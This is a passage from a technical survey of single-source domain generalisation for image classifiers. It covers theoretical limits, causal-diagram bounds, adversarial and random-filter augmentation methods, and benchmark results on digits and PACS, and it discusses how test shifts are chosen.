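If the model can be non-linear, the number of training domains alone cannot guarantee that it relies only on stable features. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a classifier that uses only stable features on inputs typical of the training domains and all features elsewhere. It almost satisfies the IRM penalty, but it makes the same predictions as ERM on nearly every input from a sufficiently distant domain. Training domains rule out such classifiers only if they cover approximately the whole range of possible domains.

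In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) drop the linear model. They assume that domains are drawn independently from a hyper-distribution, and that at least one candidate classifier has a reasonably low error, say 30%, on every domain. They assume nothing else about how the domains are related. The learner has to find a classifier with error at most $\tau$ on all but a small share of new domains.

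The number of domains required depends on a quantity called the domain shattering dimension. The candidates shatter a set of domains, with margin $\alpha$, if for every way of splitting the set into two groups, some candidate has error below $\tau - \alpha$ on every domain in one group and above $\tau$ on every domain in the other. The dimension $d$ is the size of the largest set the candidates shatter. When $d$ is large, a candidate's good results on some domains are weak evidence of how it will do on others.

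The procedure that Dwork and colleagues analyse picks the classifier whose worst error on the observed domains is lowest. With $n$ observed domains and a permitted failure probability of $\delta$, the share of new domains on which this classifier misses the threshold is at most of order

$$\frac{d\,\log^2 n + \log(1/\delta)}{n}$$

A lower bound of order $(d + \log(1/\delta))/n$, capped at a constant, applies to any learner on a slightly enlarged family of domains. $n$ is the number of domains, not examples, and when $n = 1$ the procedure reduces to ERM.

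The shape-and-colour example shows why assuming that a good candidate exists is not enough for a learner with one source. Suppose that half of all domains look like the source and the other half look like target A, so that following shape is perfect on every domain. If the other half look like target B instead, following colour is perfect on every domain. A learner whose single domain looks like the source cannot tell these situations apart. If the learner had five independently drawn domains, the chance that all of them look like the source would be 1 in 32, and any other draw would show which rule is right. The proof of the lower bound uses a similar construction, with one domain on which every candidate is right and others that differ by reversed labels.

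In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026) drop the hyper-distribution as well, and let an adversary choose both the sources and the target. They are motivated by the case of a diagnostic tool built with data from large research hospitals and used in rural populations. Their analysis covers any number of sources, including one. The learner can rule out candidates that have a high error on any source, but cannot tell which of the remaining candidates will do well on the unseen target. It can therefore guarantee only that it will do about as well on the target as the worst remaining candidate. In the shape-and-colour example, all four rules remain, and on either target the worst of them is always wrong, so the guarantee is worthless. Adding sources with the same distribution would not rule out any more candidates.

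### Real shifts are not arbitrary

One reply to the argument is that target B cannot occur, because nobody expects to find a street where every 0 means 1. This means rejecting the premise that both targets are possible. If only target A can occur, following shape is correct.

For digits, shape is surely the right feature to trust over colour, but that knowledge does not come from the source images. Suppose the task were to sort ripe tomatoes from unripe ones, and all the ripe tomatoes in the source happened to be round and all the unripe ones oval. The table of features and labels could be the same as for the digits, yet colour would be the feature to trust.

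A weaker version of the reply is that target B is possible but unlikely. If target A has probability 0.95, following shape has an expected error of 5%, although its worst-case error is still 100%. But that probability does not come from the source data either.

Under some restrictions on the shift, one domain is enough. Dwork and colleagues describe a family of domains that share one labelling rule and in which each input's probability is between $\gamma$ and $1/\gamma$ times its probability under a common reference distribution. Any classifier's error on one such domain is then at most $1/\gamma^2$ times its error on another. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an error of 5% on the source means at most about 6.2% on the target. But this family cannot contain both MNIST and SVHN, because most street photographs have essentially no chance of appearing in MNIST. Arjovsky says the general difficulty is to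 find assumptions that are nearly true in real problems and still strong enough to improve results.

### Architectures have preferences

Training favours some classifiers over others that fit the source equally well, so the third premise is false for real networks. For instance, a convolutional network with pooling tends to give similar outputs when a digit moves by a few pixels, even if every digit in the source is centred. Such a preference helps when it matches the task.

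Lin and colleagues tested whether built-in preferences can replace domain labels. They used Coloured MNIST, in which the label depends on digit shape and colour is spurious, and built a counterpart, MCOLOR, with these roles swapped. The training data for each combined two domains. In the test domain, the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time. EIIL uses the mistakes of an ordinary model to divide the data into inferred domains, then looks for invariance across them. LfF ("learning from failures") gives more weight to examples that a shallow network gets wrong.

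| Test accuracy (%) | Domain labels | Coloured MNIST | MCOLOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| LfF | No | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

Every method without domain labels scored well below 50% on one of the two datasets. EIIL assumes that the ordinary model, trained with ERM, has relied on a spurious feature. ERM relied mostly on colour in both datasets, so the assumption held on Coloured MNIST, where colour was spurious, but not on MCOLOR, where colour was the stable feature.

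Someone who builds digit readers can reasonably ignore MCOLOR because it is artificial, but doing so relies on knowledge about digits. A preference for shape is useful only because that knowledge is correct. The proof for targets A and B covers every rule, whatever architecture produced it, so this preference lowers the error on A only by raising it on B.

### Side information

A learner may also have information besides the source images and their labels, which denies the first premise. Pretraining on other images is one way to acquire some. Lin and colleagues studied another kind, extra variables such as the time or place of each observation, and used them to divide a pooled source into domains. In their setting, the method finds the stable features if two conditions hold, and both are also necessary:

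- Once the stable features are known, the extra variable adds no information about the label.
- For every spurious feature, some division of the data based on the extra variable changes how that feature relates to the label.

The variable must come from outside. Lin and colleagues proved that dividing the data by label, or weighting each example according to its input and label, as EIIL does, violates the requirement that the variable add no information about the label.

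In one of the paper's experiments, models were trained to classify land cover from satellite data outside Africa and tested in Africa. ERM reached 58.3%. The paper's method reached 66.1% with latitude and longitude as the extra variables, but only 62.5% with climate variables. The paper attributes the lower score to climate itself being informative about land cover.

Extra variables of this kind cannot help when the source is fully homogeneous. In the shape-and-colour example, colour matches the label in every source image, so dividing the images by time or place could not make that relation vary. The land-cover source spans several continents, so it is "single" only in the sense that it has no domain labels.

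### Causal diagrams

Another kind of outside information is a description of what may change between source and target. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) represents this with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects and marks show which variables have mechanisms that may differ between the two. The paper then finds the highest target risk among all causal models that agree with the diagram and reproduce the source data. This gives a tight upper bound, meaning that no smaller upper bound would be valid for all these models.

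This works even with one source. The table below applies the idea to the pooled distribution from Lin and colleagues, treated as a single source. Each row gives the highest possible error rates under a different assumption about the target.

| What may change in the target | Follow $X_1$ | Follow $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ causes the label, and only the way $X_2$ depends on the label may change | 25% | 100% |
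| $X_2$ causes the label, and only the way $X_1$ depends on the label may change | 100% | 15% |
| Both features cause the label, and only their frequencies may change | 65.4% | 34.6% |

The last row is covariate shift. In the worst case, the two features disagree on every target input, and $X_2$ is wrong on $0.1125/0.325$, or 34.6%, of them. ERM follows $X_2$ whichever row applies, which is the better choice in two rows but can be very inaccurate in the other.

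Jalaldoust and colleagues ran a similar test on Coloured MNIST with two source domains and a diagram in which only the mechanism for colour could change. The worst-case error was about 95% for ERM and 65% for IRM. A classifier trained using the diagram reached about 25%, the lowest possible. They acknowledge that the comparison is uneven because ERM and IRM did not use the diagram.

A diagram can also show that a feature is safe to use even if it does not cause the label. In a synthetic example with three domains, a classifier that used only the causes of the label had an error of 20% in each domain. Another classifier used an effect of the label that was produced by the same mechanism in every domain, and its error was between 3% and 5%.

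The right diagram is difficult to obtain because the source distribution fits all three rows of the table equally well, so it cannot show which one is true. With photographs, the data consist of pixels, so somebody also has to decide that "shape" and "colour" are the relevant variables before marking which of them may change.

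## Assumptions about the shift and the training methods built on them

A causal diagram explicitly shows which mechanisms may differ between source and target. Most training methods for single-source image classification rely on the same kind of assumption, but it is implicit in the altered images they add to the training data. For example, a researcher who blurs MNIST digits and keeps their labels assumes that target images may be blurrier than the source and that blur does not turn one digit into another. The extra images are of little use if target images are not blurrier, and they train the model on incorrect labels if blur does change the digit.

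### A ball of distributions around the source

The worst-case objective of Volpi and colleagues assumes that the target lies within some distance $\rho$ of the source. The meaning of this assumption depends on how they measure distance. Let $g(x)$ be the features that the network computes in its last hidden layer, just before the final layer turns them into class scores. Moving an example $(x, y)$ to $(x', y')$ costs

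$$c_\theta\big((x,y),(x',y')\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|g(x)-g(x')\|^2 + \infty\cdot \mathbf{1}\{y \ne y'\}$$

The last term makes it infinitely expensive to change a label. The subscript $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, on which $g$ depends. The distance $D_\theta(Q, P_S)$ between two distributions is then the lowest average cost of turning one into the other, over all ways of pairing their examples. This is a Wasserstein distance, and putting it into the worst-case objective gives

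$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q:\, D_\theta(Q,P_S)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}[\ell(\theta;x,y)]$$

Volpi and colleagues measured the distance between images using learned features rather than pixels, because colouring a grey digit changes nearly every pixel but not what the image shows. They hoped that feature distances would follow differences in meaning. In a direct comparison on digits, the feature distance gave better results on unseen datasets than the pixel distance.

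Nobody can search all distributions within a given radius, so the method replaces the limit $\rho$ with a price $\gamma$ per unit of distance:

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_Q \big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;x,y)] - \gamma D_\theta(Q,P_S)\big\}$$

A high price keeps $Q$ near the source, and a low one lets it move further away. The change makes the problem much easier, because the total cost is an average over examples and no example's move restricts another's. The supremum over distributions therefore equals the average over the source of a separate quantity for each example, the robust surrogate loss:

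$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;x_0,y_0) = \sup_x \big\{\ell(\theta;x,y_0) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|g(x)-g(x_0)\|^2\big\}$$

### A linear example

Suppose the network has a single feature and the loss rises by 2 for each unit increase in that feature. If the feature moves by $u$, the penalised loss changes by $2u - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}u^2$. The adversary's best move is $u = 2/\gamma$, where the derivative, $2 - \gamma u$, is zero.

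| | Any $\gamma$ | $\gamma = 10$ | $\gamma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement of the feature | $2/\gamma$ | 0.2 | 2 |
| Increase in the loss | $4/\gamma$ | 0.4 | 4 |
| Penalty | $2/\gamma$ | 0.2 | 2 |
| Increase in the surrogate loss | $2/\gamma$ | 0.2 | 2 |
| Transport cost | $2/\gamma^2$ | 0.02 | 2 |

If every source example behaves like this one, the transport cost in the last row is the radius $\rho$ that corresponds to each value of $\gamma$. Dividing $\gamma$ by ten multiplies the radius by a hundred.

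With a gradient of length $a$ in place of 2, the surrogate loss rises by $a^2/(2\gamma)$. The main text of the paper gives a different constant:

$$\phi_\gamma = \ell + \frac{1}{\gamma}\|\nabla_z \ell\|^2 + O\!\left(\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\right)$$

where $z$ stands for the features. For a gradient of 2, this formula gives a rise of $4/\gamma$, which is the increase in the loss before subtracting the penalty and twice the increase in the surrogate. The proof in the paper's appendix reaches the right constant. It shows that the rise lies between $\|\nabla_z\ell\|^2/(2(\gamma+L))$ and $\|\nabla_z\ell\|^2/(2(\gamma-L))$, where $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change. A linear loss has $L = 0$, so both limits equal $2/\gamma$. The factor of 2 is missing from the bounds as the paper states them, which leaves the upper bound true but loose and makes the lower bound false in this example. The slip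 does not affect training, because the algorithm never uses the expansion.

The expansion also implies that the method at first barely changes a digit the network already classifies correctly with near certainty, and changes an ambiguous one more. This is because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is the average of the class weight vectors, weighted by predicted probability, minus the weight vector of the correct class. It shrinks to zero as the network becomes certain of the right answer.

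### The alternating algorithm

The algorithm switches between training the network and making harder images for it:

1. Train the network for a fixed number of steps on the current data (100 steps in the digit experiments).
2. Draw as many examples from the current data as the original source contained. For each one, change the pixels by gradient ascent on the loss minus the penalty, using 15 steps for digits.
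3. Add the altered images to the data with their original labels, and return to step 1.

After $K$ rounds, training continues on the enlarged dataset. Starting from 10,000 MNIST images, two rounds produce a dataset of 30,000.

An image drawn in a later round may be an altered copy, and the penalty then measures only the distance from that copy. Images can therefore drift further from the source than a single round allows. In the linear example with $\gamma = 10$, three rounds could move a feature by 0.6. The penalty for moving that far directly from the source is 0.18, nine times the penalty for one round.

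### What the guarantee covers

The definition of the surrogate loss gives a bound that holds for every distribution $Q$ within distance $\rho$ of the source:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \le \gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_{P_S}[\phi_\gamma]$$

In the linear example with $\gamma = 10$ and $\rho = 0.02$, the right-hand side exceeds the source loss by $0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4$, which equals the worst possible increase. But for a real network, 15 steps of gradient ascent may miss the worst image. The computed surrogate can then be too low, so it is not a guaranteed upper bound on the loss on $Q$.

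The guarantee also excludes many targets because changing a label counts as an infinite distance. If two distributions contain the digits in different proportions, turning one into the other requires changing some labels, so the distance between them is infinite. SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, has a larger share of ones than MNIST, so it lies outside every ball of finite radius around MNIST. Any improvement on SVHN is therefore an experimental finding that the guarantee does not explain.

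Even for targets with the right label frequencies, nobody knows what radius to prepare for. Volpi and colleagues propose training seven models with $\gamma$ between 1 and $10^{-6}$ and using, for each test image, the model that assigns the highest probability to its own answer. This requires no target labels, but a model can be confident and wrong. It is doubtful that $\gamma$ controlled the radius in their experiments. At $\gamma = 10^{-6}$, the move in the linear example would be two million units long, so the limit of 15 steps probably restricted the move more than the penalty did. After one round, accuracy on SVHN ranged from 28.4% to 33.1% for values of $\gamma$ from $10^{-6}$ to $10^4$, with no clear trend.

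The distance also depends on the network being trained. Multiplying all the features by 10 and dividing the final layer's weights by 10 leaves the network's predictions unchanged, but in the linear example it reduces the gradient from 2 to 0.2. The best move becomes $0.2/\gamma$ in the new units, or $0.02/\gamma$ in the old ones, a hundredth of its former size. The same $\gamma$ can describe very different sets of targets for two networks that make the same predictions, and the set can change during training.

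Finally, the method assumes that altering an image does not change its correct label. The infinite cost only stops the algorithm from changing the recorded label. If gradient ascent adds a bar to a 1 and makes it look like a 7, the image is still labelled 1 in the training data. In the earlier example with shape and colour, changing the colour of a green 1 while keeping its label produces an image whose label is correct in target A and wrong in target B. Changing its shape does the reverse. A ball wide enough to include both changes contains contradictory targets, and no classifier can do well on all of them.

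### Results on digits and street scenes

Volpi and colleagues tested 44 combinations of $\gamma$ and the number of rounds on the digit benchmark. The table compares the accuracy of ERM with the lowest and highest accuracies from these combinations.

| Accuracy (%) | ERM | Lowest of 44 | Highest of 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 28.3 | 28.4 | 34.6 |
| MNIST-M | 54.8 | 53.9 | 60.1 |
| SYN | 40.6 | 40.5 | 45.0 |
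| USPS | 78.9 | 75.8 | 78.8 |

Volpi's method nearly always helped on the three datasets that look least like MNIST, though by a few points at most. On USPS, which resembles MNIST, all 44 combinations scored below ERM. Their average was 77.5%, which is 1.4 points lower than ERM, and this gap is about the size of the variation between ERM's own training runs. In Qiao and colleagues' comparison, Volpi's method scored slightly higher than ERM on USPS, at 77.26% against 76.94%. The method's score is almost the same in the two papers, so the disagreement comes mostly from the ERM baseline.

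The experiments on computer-rendered street scenes gave larger effects in both directions. Performance is given as mean intersection over union, which compares the area a network assigns to each kind of object with the true area. When the source was night-time motorway scenes, the average over ten target conditions rose from 13.1 for ERM to 21.8. Volpi and colleagues suggest that ERM had become strongly biased towards dark scenes. When the source was spring scenes from a city resembling New York, the average fell from 20.2 to 17.9, and ERM did better on nine of the ten targets.

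### M-ADA: far in pixels, near in features

Qiao and colleagues argue that the penalty on feature distance keeps the altered images too close to the source. They assume that a target will look quite different from the source in pixels but stay close to it in features. Their method, M-ADA (meta-learning based adversarial domain augmentation), therefore covers distributions that are at most $\rho$ from the source in feature space and at least some minimum distance from it in pixel space. The source does not meet the second condition, so M-ADA trains on it separately.

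The method needs a way to tell whether an image has moved away from the source. It uses an autoencoder $V$, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on MNIST tends to rebuild similar digits well and unfamiliar images badly, so a large rebuilding error suggests that an image lies outside the source. M-ADA changes the pixels of each image $x^+$ to increase

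$$\ell(\theta;x^+,y) - \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\|g(x^+)-g(x)\|^2 + \beta\|x^+-V(x^+)\|^2$$

The second term pulls the image back in feature space, and the third pushes it away in pixel space. After each round, M-ADA retrains the autoencoder on the new images, so the next round has to produce images that differ from those the autoencoder has been trained on.

M-ADA also changes how the classifier learns from these pseudo-domains. It first takes a trial gradient step on the source, which gives temporary weights $\hat\theta$. It then measures the loss of $\hat\theta$ on every pseudo-domain and updates the original weights to reduce

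$$R_S(\theta) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} R_{S_k^+}(\hat\theta)$$

where $S_k^+$ is the $k$-th pseudo-domain and $R$ is the average training loss on it. This favours weights from which learning on the source also helps on the pseudo-domains. It should help on a real target to the extent that the target differs from the source in the way the pseudo-domains do.

M-ADA averaged 59.49% accuracy over the four digit targets, compared with 49.29% for ERM. Removing the autoencoder term lowered the average to 55.43%, removing the trial step lowered it to 58.55%, and removing the penalty on feature distance lowered it to 58.70%. The feature-distance penalty, which M-ADA takes from Volpi's worst-case ball, therefore contributed less than a percentage point, while the autoencoder term, which pushes images away from the source, contributed about four.

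### Random convolutions: shape matters, texture does not

The search for harmful images may not be necessary. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions*, propose RandConv, which passes training images through random filters:

1. Choose a filter width $k$ of 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels.
2. Draw the filter's weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/(3k^2)$.
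3. Compute each output pixel, in each of three colour channels, as a weighted sum of the $k \times k$ patch around it in all three input channels.
4. Replace the original image with the output half the time, or, in another version, always blend the two in a random proportion.

The sum in step 3 has $3k^2$ terms, so the chosen variance keeps the output values at about the same scale as the input. Similar patches produce similar outputs, so an area of uniform texture remains a recognisable area. The filter preserves outlines larger than itself and scrambles finer detail. A filter of width 1 only changes colours. An additional loss term penalises the network for giving different predictions for three random versions of the same image.

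RandConv is based on the assumption that the label depends on shapes larger than the filter, and that a classifier does not need colour or fine texture. This assumption suits digits well. In one test, altering 10% of the training images with filters of width 1 raised average accuracy from 53.53% to 69.19%, nearly ten points above M-ADA's average. Ordinary random changes of brightness, contrast and saturation raised it to 56.98%.

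The difference is probably because random filters can reverse light and dark. An MNIST image has the same values in all three colour channels, so a filter of width 1 multiplies the image by a random number in each output channel. That number is negative half the time, which makes the digit darker than its background in that channel. House numbers are often dark on light, whereas MNIST digits are always light on dark, and ordinary contrast changes do not reverse them.

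The full blended version averaged 72.88%. Xu and colleagues also tested RandConv on a much larger problem. They trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on ImageNet and tested it on sketches of the same classes. RandConv raised accuracy from 10.28% to 18.09%. On images whose shape suggests one class and whose texture suggests another, it raised the share of decisions that followed shape from about 25% to 48%.

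### Learning to Diversify: styles that reveal little about the original

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Diversify for Single Domain Generalization*, combine random filters with an adversary. Their method, L2D, has a generator that applies several transformations to each image. Each transformation passes the image through a convolution, whose weights L2D redraws at every iteration, and produces a feature map $f$. It then standardises this map and gives it a new scale $\sigma_k$ and a new average $\mu_k$:

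$$f' = \sigma_k\,\frac{f-\mu}{\sigma}+\mu_k$$

A second convolution turns the result back into an image, and the generator mixes the images from all the transformations in random proportions. Only $\sigma_k$ and $\mu_k$ are learned, and they can vary across the image.

The generator learns to reduce the mutual information between the features $z$ of the original and the features $z^+$ of the altered image. Mutual information measures how much knowing one tells us about the other:

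$$I(z;z^+) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(z^+\mid z)}{p(z^+)}\right]$$

L2D estimates the conditional distribution because it cannot compute it exactly. The classifier then trains on both the original and altered images, with an extra term that draws the features of same-class images closer together.

Reducing the mutual information between the features of the original and altered images too far would remove information about the label. If ten digits are equally common and the digit that both images show can be identified from either image's features, the two sets of features share at least $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits. Below this level, at least one set must have lost information about the digit. L2D therefore adds a second term to the generator's objective, which keeps the distribution of altered features in each class close to that of the originals. The method assumes that domains differ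 in styles that its generator can produce, and that staying near the right class in feature space is enough to preserve the label.

In the paper's PACS experiment, an AlexNet pretrained on ImageNet was trained on photographs and averaged 55.24% accuracy on art, cartoons and sketches. The average was 45.39% without the generator and 53.63% with a generator not trained to reduce mutual information. Most of the gain therefore came from training on altered images, and the adversarial search for new styles added 1.6 points.

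### Meta-causal learning: a list of possible causes

Convolutions cannot imitate every change that might occur in a target. In *Meta-causal Learning for Single Domain Generalization*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) instead list 16 factors by hand. Twelve concern light, colour and noise, such as brightness or inversion, and four concern geometry, such as shear. The method, MCL, tries to work out which factors have affected an image and to undo their effect:

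1. Apply a random selection of the factors to a source image to create an altered copy.
2. Record the classifier's prediction for the copy.
3. For each factor in the list, alter the copy again at several strengths and average the predictions.
4. Subtract each average from the original prediction, and treat the difference as that factor's causal effect.
5. Convert these effects into weights with a small network.
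6. Pass the copy's features through a separate correction for each factor, and combine the corrected features using the weights.

During training, the combined features should match those of the unaltered source image and lead to the correct label. At test time, MCL repeats steps 2 to 6 for each target image. This stays within the single-source setting because the weights do not change and the prediction depends only on that image.

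MCL assumes that a combination of the listed factors can describe the target. It also assumes, less securely, that the effect of altering an image again reveals what altered it in the first place. Suppose the classifier gives the right digit a probability of 0.6, which falls to 0.5 after changes in brightness and to 0.2 after adding noise. This shows that the classifier is more sensitive to noise than to brightness on this image, but not that noise separates the target from the source. The shift might instead come from something missing from the list, such as a neighbouring digit in the crop.

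The evidence for correct diagnosis comes from CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs with artificial corruptions. In the examples Chen and colleagues show, the method gave the noise factor the highest weight when the corruption was Gaussian noise. But Gaussian noise was already on their list, so the assumption was true by construction.

With ResNet-18 on PACS, averaged over the four possible sources, the base network scored 54.97%. Training on the altered images raised this to 67.32%, and the complete method reached 69.86%. Correcting the features without inferring causes gave 63.39%, so the corrections helped only when the method inferred causes. Training on the listed alterations still accounted for more than four fifths of the total gain.

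### Adversaries that choose from a menu

Recent methods often combine a person's list of alterations with an adversary's search for the hardest ones. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Data Augmentation for Single Domain Generalization via Lyapunov Exponent-Guided Optimization*, keep the structure of Volpi's penalty but limit the adversary to image transformations $\tau$ with adjustable settings $\omega$. Apart from a term that keeps the weights small, their objective is

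$$\min_\theta \max_\omega \; \mathbb{E}_{P_S}\big[\ell(\theta;\tau(x;\omega),y)-\lambda\, d_\theta(\tau(x;\omega),x)\big]$$

where $d_\theta$ is again a distance between features. The adversary can no longer alter pixels freely, so it is less likely to draw a bar through a 1. In exchange, the method can prepare only for shifts that its transformations resemble.

The paper's new element is LEAwareSGD, a method that adjusts the learning rate, the size of each training step. It uses a Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast a small difference in the network's weights grows or shrinks during training. Whenever the exponent rises, the method multiplies the learning rate by $e^{-\beta\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the rise and $\beta$ is 0.1. A rise of 0.5 lowers the rate by about 5%. The adjustment is based on the assumption that weights near the boundary between stable and unstable training behaviour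 generalise better. It involves no assumption about which shifts will occur.

On PACS, Zhang and colleagues report an accuracy, averaged over the four sources, of 57.80% for ERM and 69.46% for LEAwareSGD. AdvST, an earlier method that also makes standard image transformations adversarial, reached 67.06% without LEAwareSGD's learning-rate rule, so it had already achieved most of the improvement over ERM.

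Heidari and colleagues use the worst-case idea more modestly. Their method, BiSDG, builds five pseudo-domains from fixed groups of three operations. One group, for example, shifts colours, adjusts contrast and inverts the brightest pixels, and another rotates, moves and shears the image. The method then divides learning into two levels:

$$\min_\omega \; L_{\text{out}}\big(\omega,\Theta^*(\omega)\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \Theta^*(\omega)=\arg\min_\Theta L_{\text{in}}(\Theta,\omega)$$

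Here $\Theta$ contains the classifier's weights, and $\omega$ contains the weights of the network that computes the prompt, a batch summary used to adjust the features. The inner loss uses source images and includes a penalty for predictions that change under small worst-case perturbations. The outer loss measures accuracy on the altered images that make up the pseudo-domains. The classifier therefore learns from source images, while the prompt network learns from the altered images how to adjust the features.

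Solving the inner problem fully for every $\omega$ would take too long, so BiSDG replaces the solution with a single gradient step. It estimates how that step depends on $\omega$ by comparing gradients at two nearby settings of the classifier's weights, which avoids computing second derivatives. Removing the penalty for small perturbations lowered BiSDG's average on digits from 82.7% to 79.2%. This penalty contributed more than the feature penalty did in M-ADA, although it covers only a small range around each image.

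### Which assumptions fit the digit targets

The table gives the digit scores from each method's own paper, except those for ERM and Volpi's method, which come from Qiao and colleagues. Small gaps between rows are unreliable because the training set-ups differ. For example, ERM averaged 53.50% in the RandConv experiments, four points more than in the table.

| Accuracy (%) | MNIST-M | SVHN | SYN | USPS | Average |
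|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.72 | 27.83 | 39.65 | 76.94 | 49.29 |
| Volpi's method | 60.41 | 35.51 | 45.32 | 77.26 | 54.62 |
| M-ADA | 67.94 | 42.55 | 48.95 | 78.53 | 59.49 |
| RandConv, blended | 87.76 | 57.52 | 62.88 | 83.36 | 72.88 |
| L2D | 87.30 | 62.86 | 63.72 | 83.97 | 74.46 |
| MCL | 78.34 | 69.94 | 78.47 | 88.54 | 78.82 |
| BiSDG | 85.2 | 70.1 | 79.8 | 96.0 | 82.7 |

The scores on individual datasets are more informative about the assumptions than the averages are. RandConv and L2D, which randomise colour and texture, score highest on MNIST-M, where the digits keep their MNIST shapes and only their colours and backgrounds change. MCL is about nine points worse there but 15 points better on SYN, whose computer-generated digits also differ in shape. MCL's list of transformations includes shear, which the random filters cannot reproduce.

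The USPS column suggests that preparing for distant domains does not always reduce accuracy on close ones, as Volpi and colleagues had suggested it might. BiSDG gains 19 points over ERM on USPS, the close target, and 42 on SVHN, the distant one. Handwriting varies in slant, size and position, and BiSDG includes alterations of all three. The loss that Volpi and colleagues saw may therefore reflect the kind of images their adversary made more than the distance it prepared for.

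### When the label depends on what the augmentation changes

Choosing alterations that preserve labels requires knowing the task, because no alteration preserves them in every task. Chen and colleagues used all 16 factors for photographs but dropped rotation and flipping for digits, because these can change what a digit means. Heidari and colleagues kept rotation for digits. A slight tilt is harmless, but a half-turn is not.

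Randomising texture can also remove useful information. Xu and colleagues tested blended RandConv with its consistency term on PACS, using three pooled styles as the source. Accuracy on sketches rose from 55.28% to 71.97%, but accuracy on photographs fell from 86.77% to 81.78%. They attribute the drop to texture being useful in photographs, especially for a network pretrained on ImageNet. They also warn that ignoring texture may hurt fine-grained recognition, such as distinguishing birds with the same outline but different plumage.

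Colour augmentation can fail completely on the tomatoes from the earlier example, where every ripe tomato in the source is red and round and every unripe one is green and oval. The augmentation adds green round tomatoes labelled "ripe" and red oval ones labelled "unripe", so only shape predicts the label across all the training data. If the target contains red oval tomatoes that are ripe and green round ones that are unripe, the classifier gets all of them wrong, although it still scores 100% on held-out source images.

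If shape matched ripeness in only 80% of the source images, a classifier that had learned to ignore colour would score at most 80% on held-out source images, while one that used colour could score 100%. The lower score would be a sign that ignoring colour was a mistake. But source accuracy would also fall if colour were a spurious feature that happened to predict the label in the source, as in Coloured MNIST, and then ignoring colour would be right.

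## How the held-out test shifts are chosen

In the tomato example, the experimenter could test the classifier on another crop, but the choice of crop would determine whether ignoring colour looked like a mistake. A crop whose ripe tomatoes are red and oval would favour a classifier that uses colour, while one whose ripe tomatoes are green and round would favour a classifier that uses shape. Published results on single-source domain generalisation depend on the choice of target in the same way.

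### Who decides what counts as unseen

The makers of a dataset choose its classes, collect the images and divide them into domains. Researchers who later test a method choose one domain as the source and others as targets, usually following earlier papers. Volpi and colleagues took their digit tests from research on domain adaptation, and Heidari and colleagues still used the same four targets in 2026. For their street scenes, Volpi and colleagues used only images from the left front camera, a choice they call arbitrary.

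To build the domains in *NICO++*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2022) chose 80 categories and ten contexts that all the categories share, such as grass and water. They entered phrases like "dog sitting on grass" into image search engines, downloaded more than a million pictures, and kept the roughly 232,000 that two annotators both accepted. The domain "grass" therefore consists of pictures that a search engine returned for such phrases and that two annotators approved.

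A target is unseen only in the sense that the training procedure has no access to it. Researchers can still examine it, and anyone who designs a method for PACS today knows that the test will include sketches.

### The main benchmarks

| Benchmark | Source | Targets | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | MNIST | SVHN, MNIST-M, SYN, USPS | Writing or typeface, colour, background |
| PACS | Photographs, or each style in turn | The other styles | Artistic style |
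| DomainNet | Usually photographs | Clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, sketches | Artistic style |
| OfficeHome | Each domain in turn | The others among art, clip art, product pictures and photographs | Style and surroundings |
| VLCS | One of four photograph collections | The other three | How people collected the pictures |
| CIFAR-10-C, ImageNet-C | Clean images | Test images with artificial noise, blur, weather or digital distortion | Image quality |
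| NICO++ | Each context in turn | The other contexts | Background, season, light |
| TerraIncognita | Wildlife pictures from one camera location | Three other locations | Location and background |
| SYNTHIA | Rendered street scenes in one place and condition | Other places and conditions | Town, weather, season, time of day |

The datasets differ greatly in size. PACS has 9,991 images in seven classes, TerraIncognita has 24,788 in ten, and DomainNet has 586,575 in 345, according to *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023).

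The test shifts also include differences that nobody designed. In PACS, a change of style is also a label shift, because the proportions of the classes change. According to the counts in *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026), every class makes up at least a tenth of the photographs, but houses make up only 2% of the sketches. The sketches include 816 horses and 80 houses, so horses count about ten times as much as houses in a model's accuracy on sketches.

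### New-looking inputs and reversed correlations

*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways in which features that do not determine the label can change. In diversity shift, the target has feature values that never occur in the source, such as pencil lines where the source has only photographs. In correlation shift, the same values occur in both source and target, but their relation to the label changes.

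Let $p$ and $q$ be the source and target distributions, and let $z$ stand for a feature that does not determine the label. Let $U$ be the set of values that occur in only one of the two domains, and $V$ the set of values that occur in both. Ye and colleagues define

$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_U |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_V \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y |p(y \mid z)-q(y \mid z)|\,dz$$

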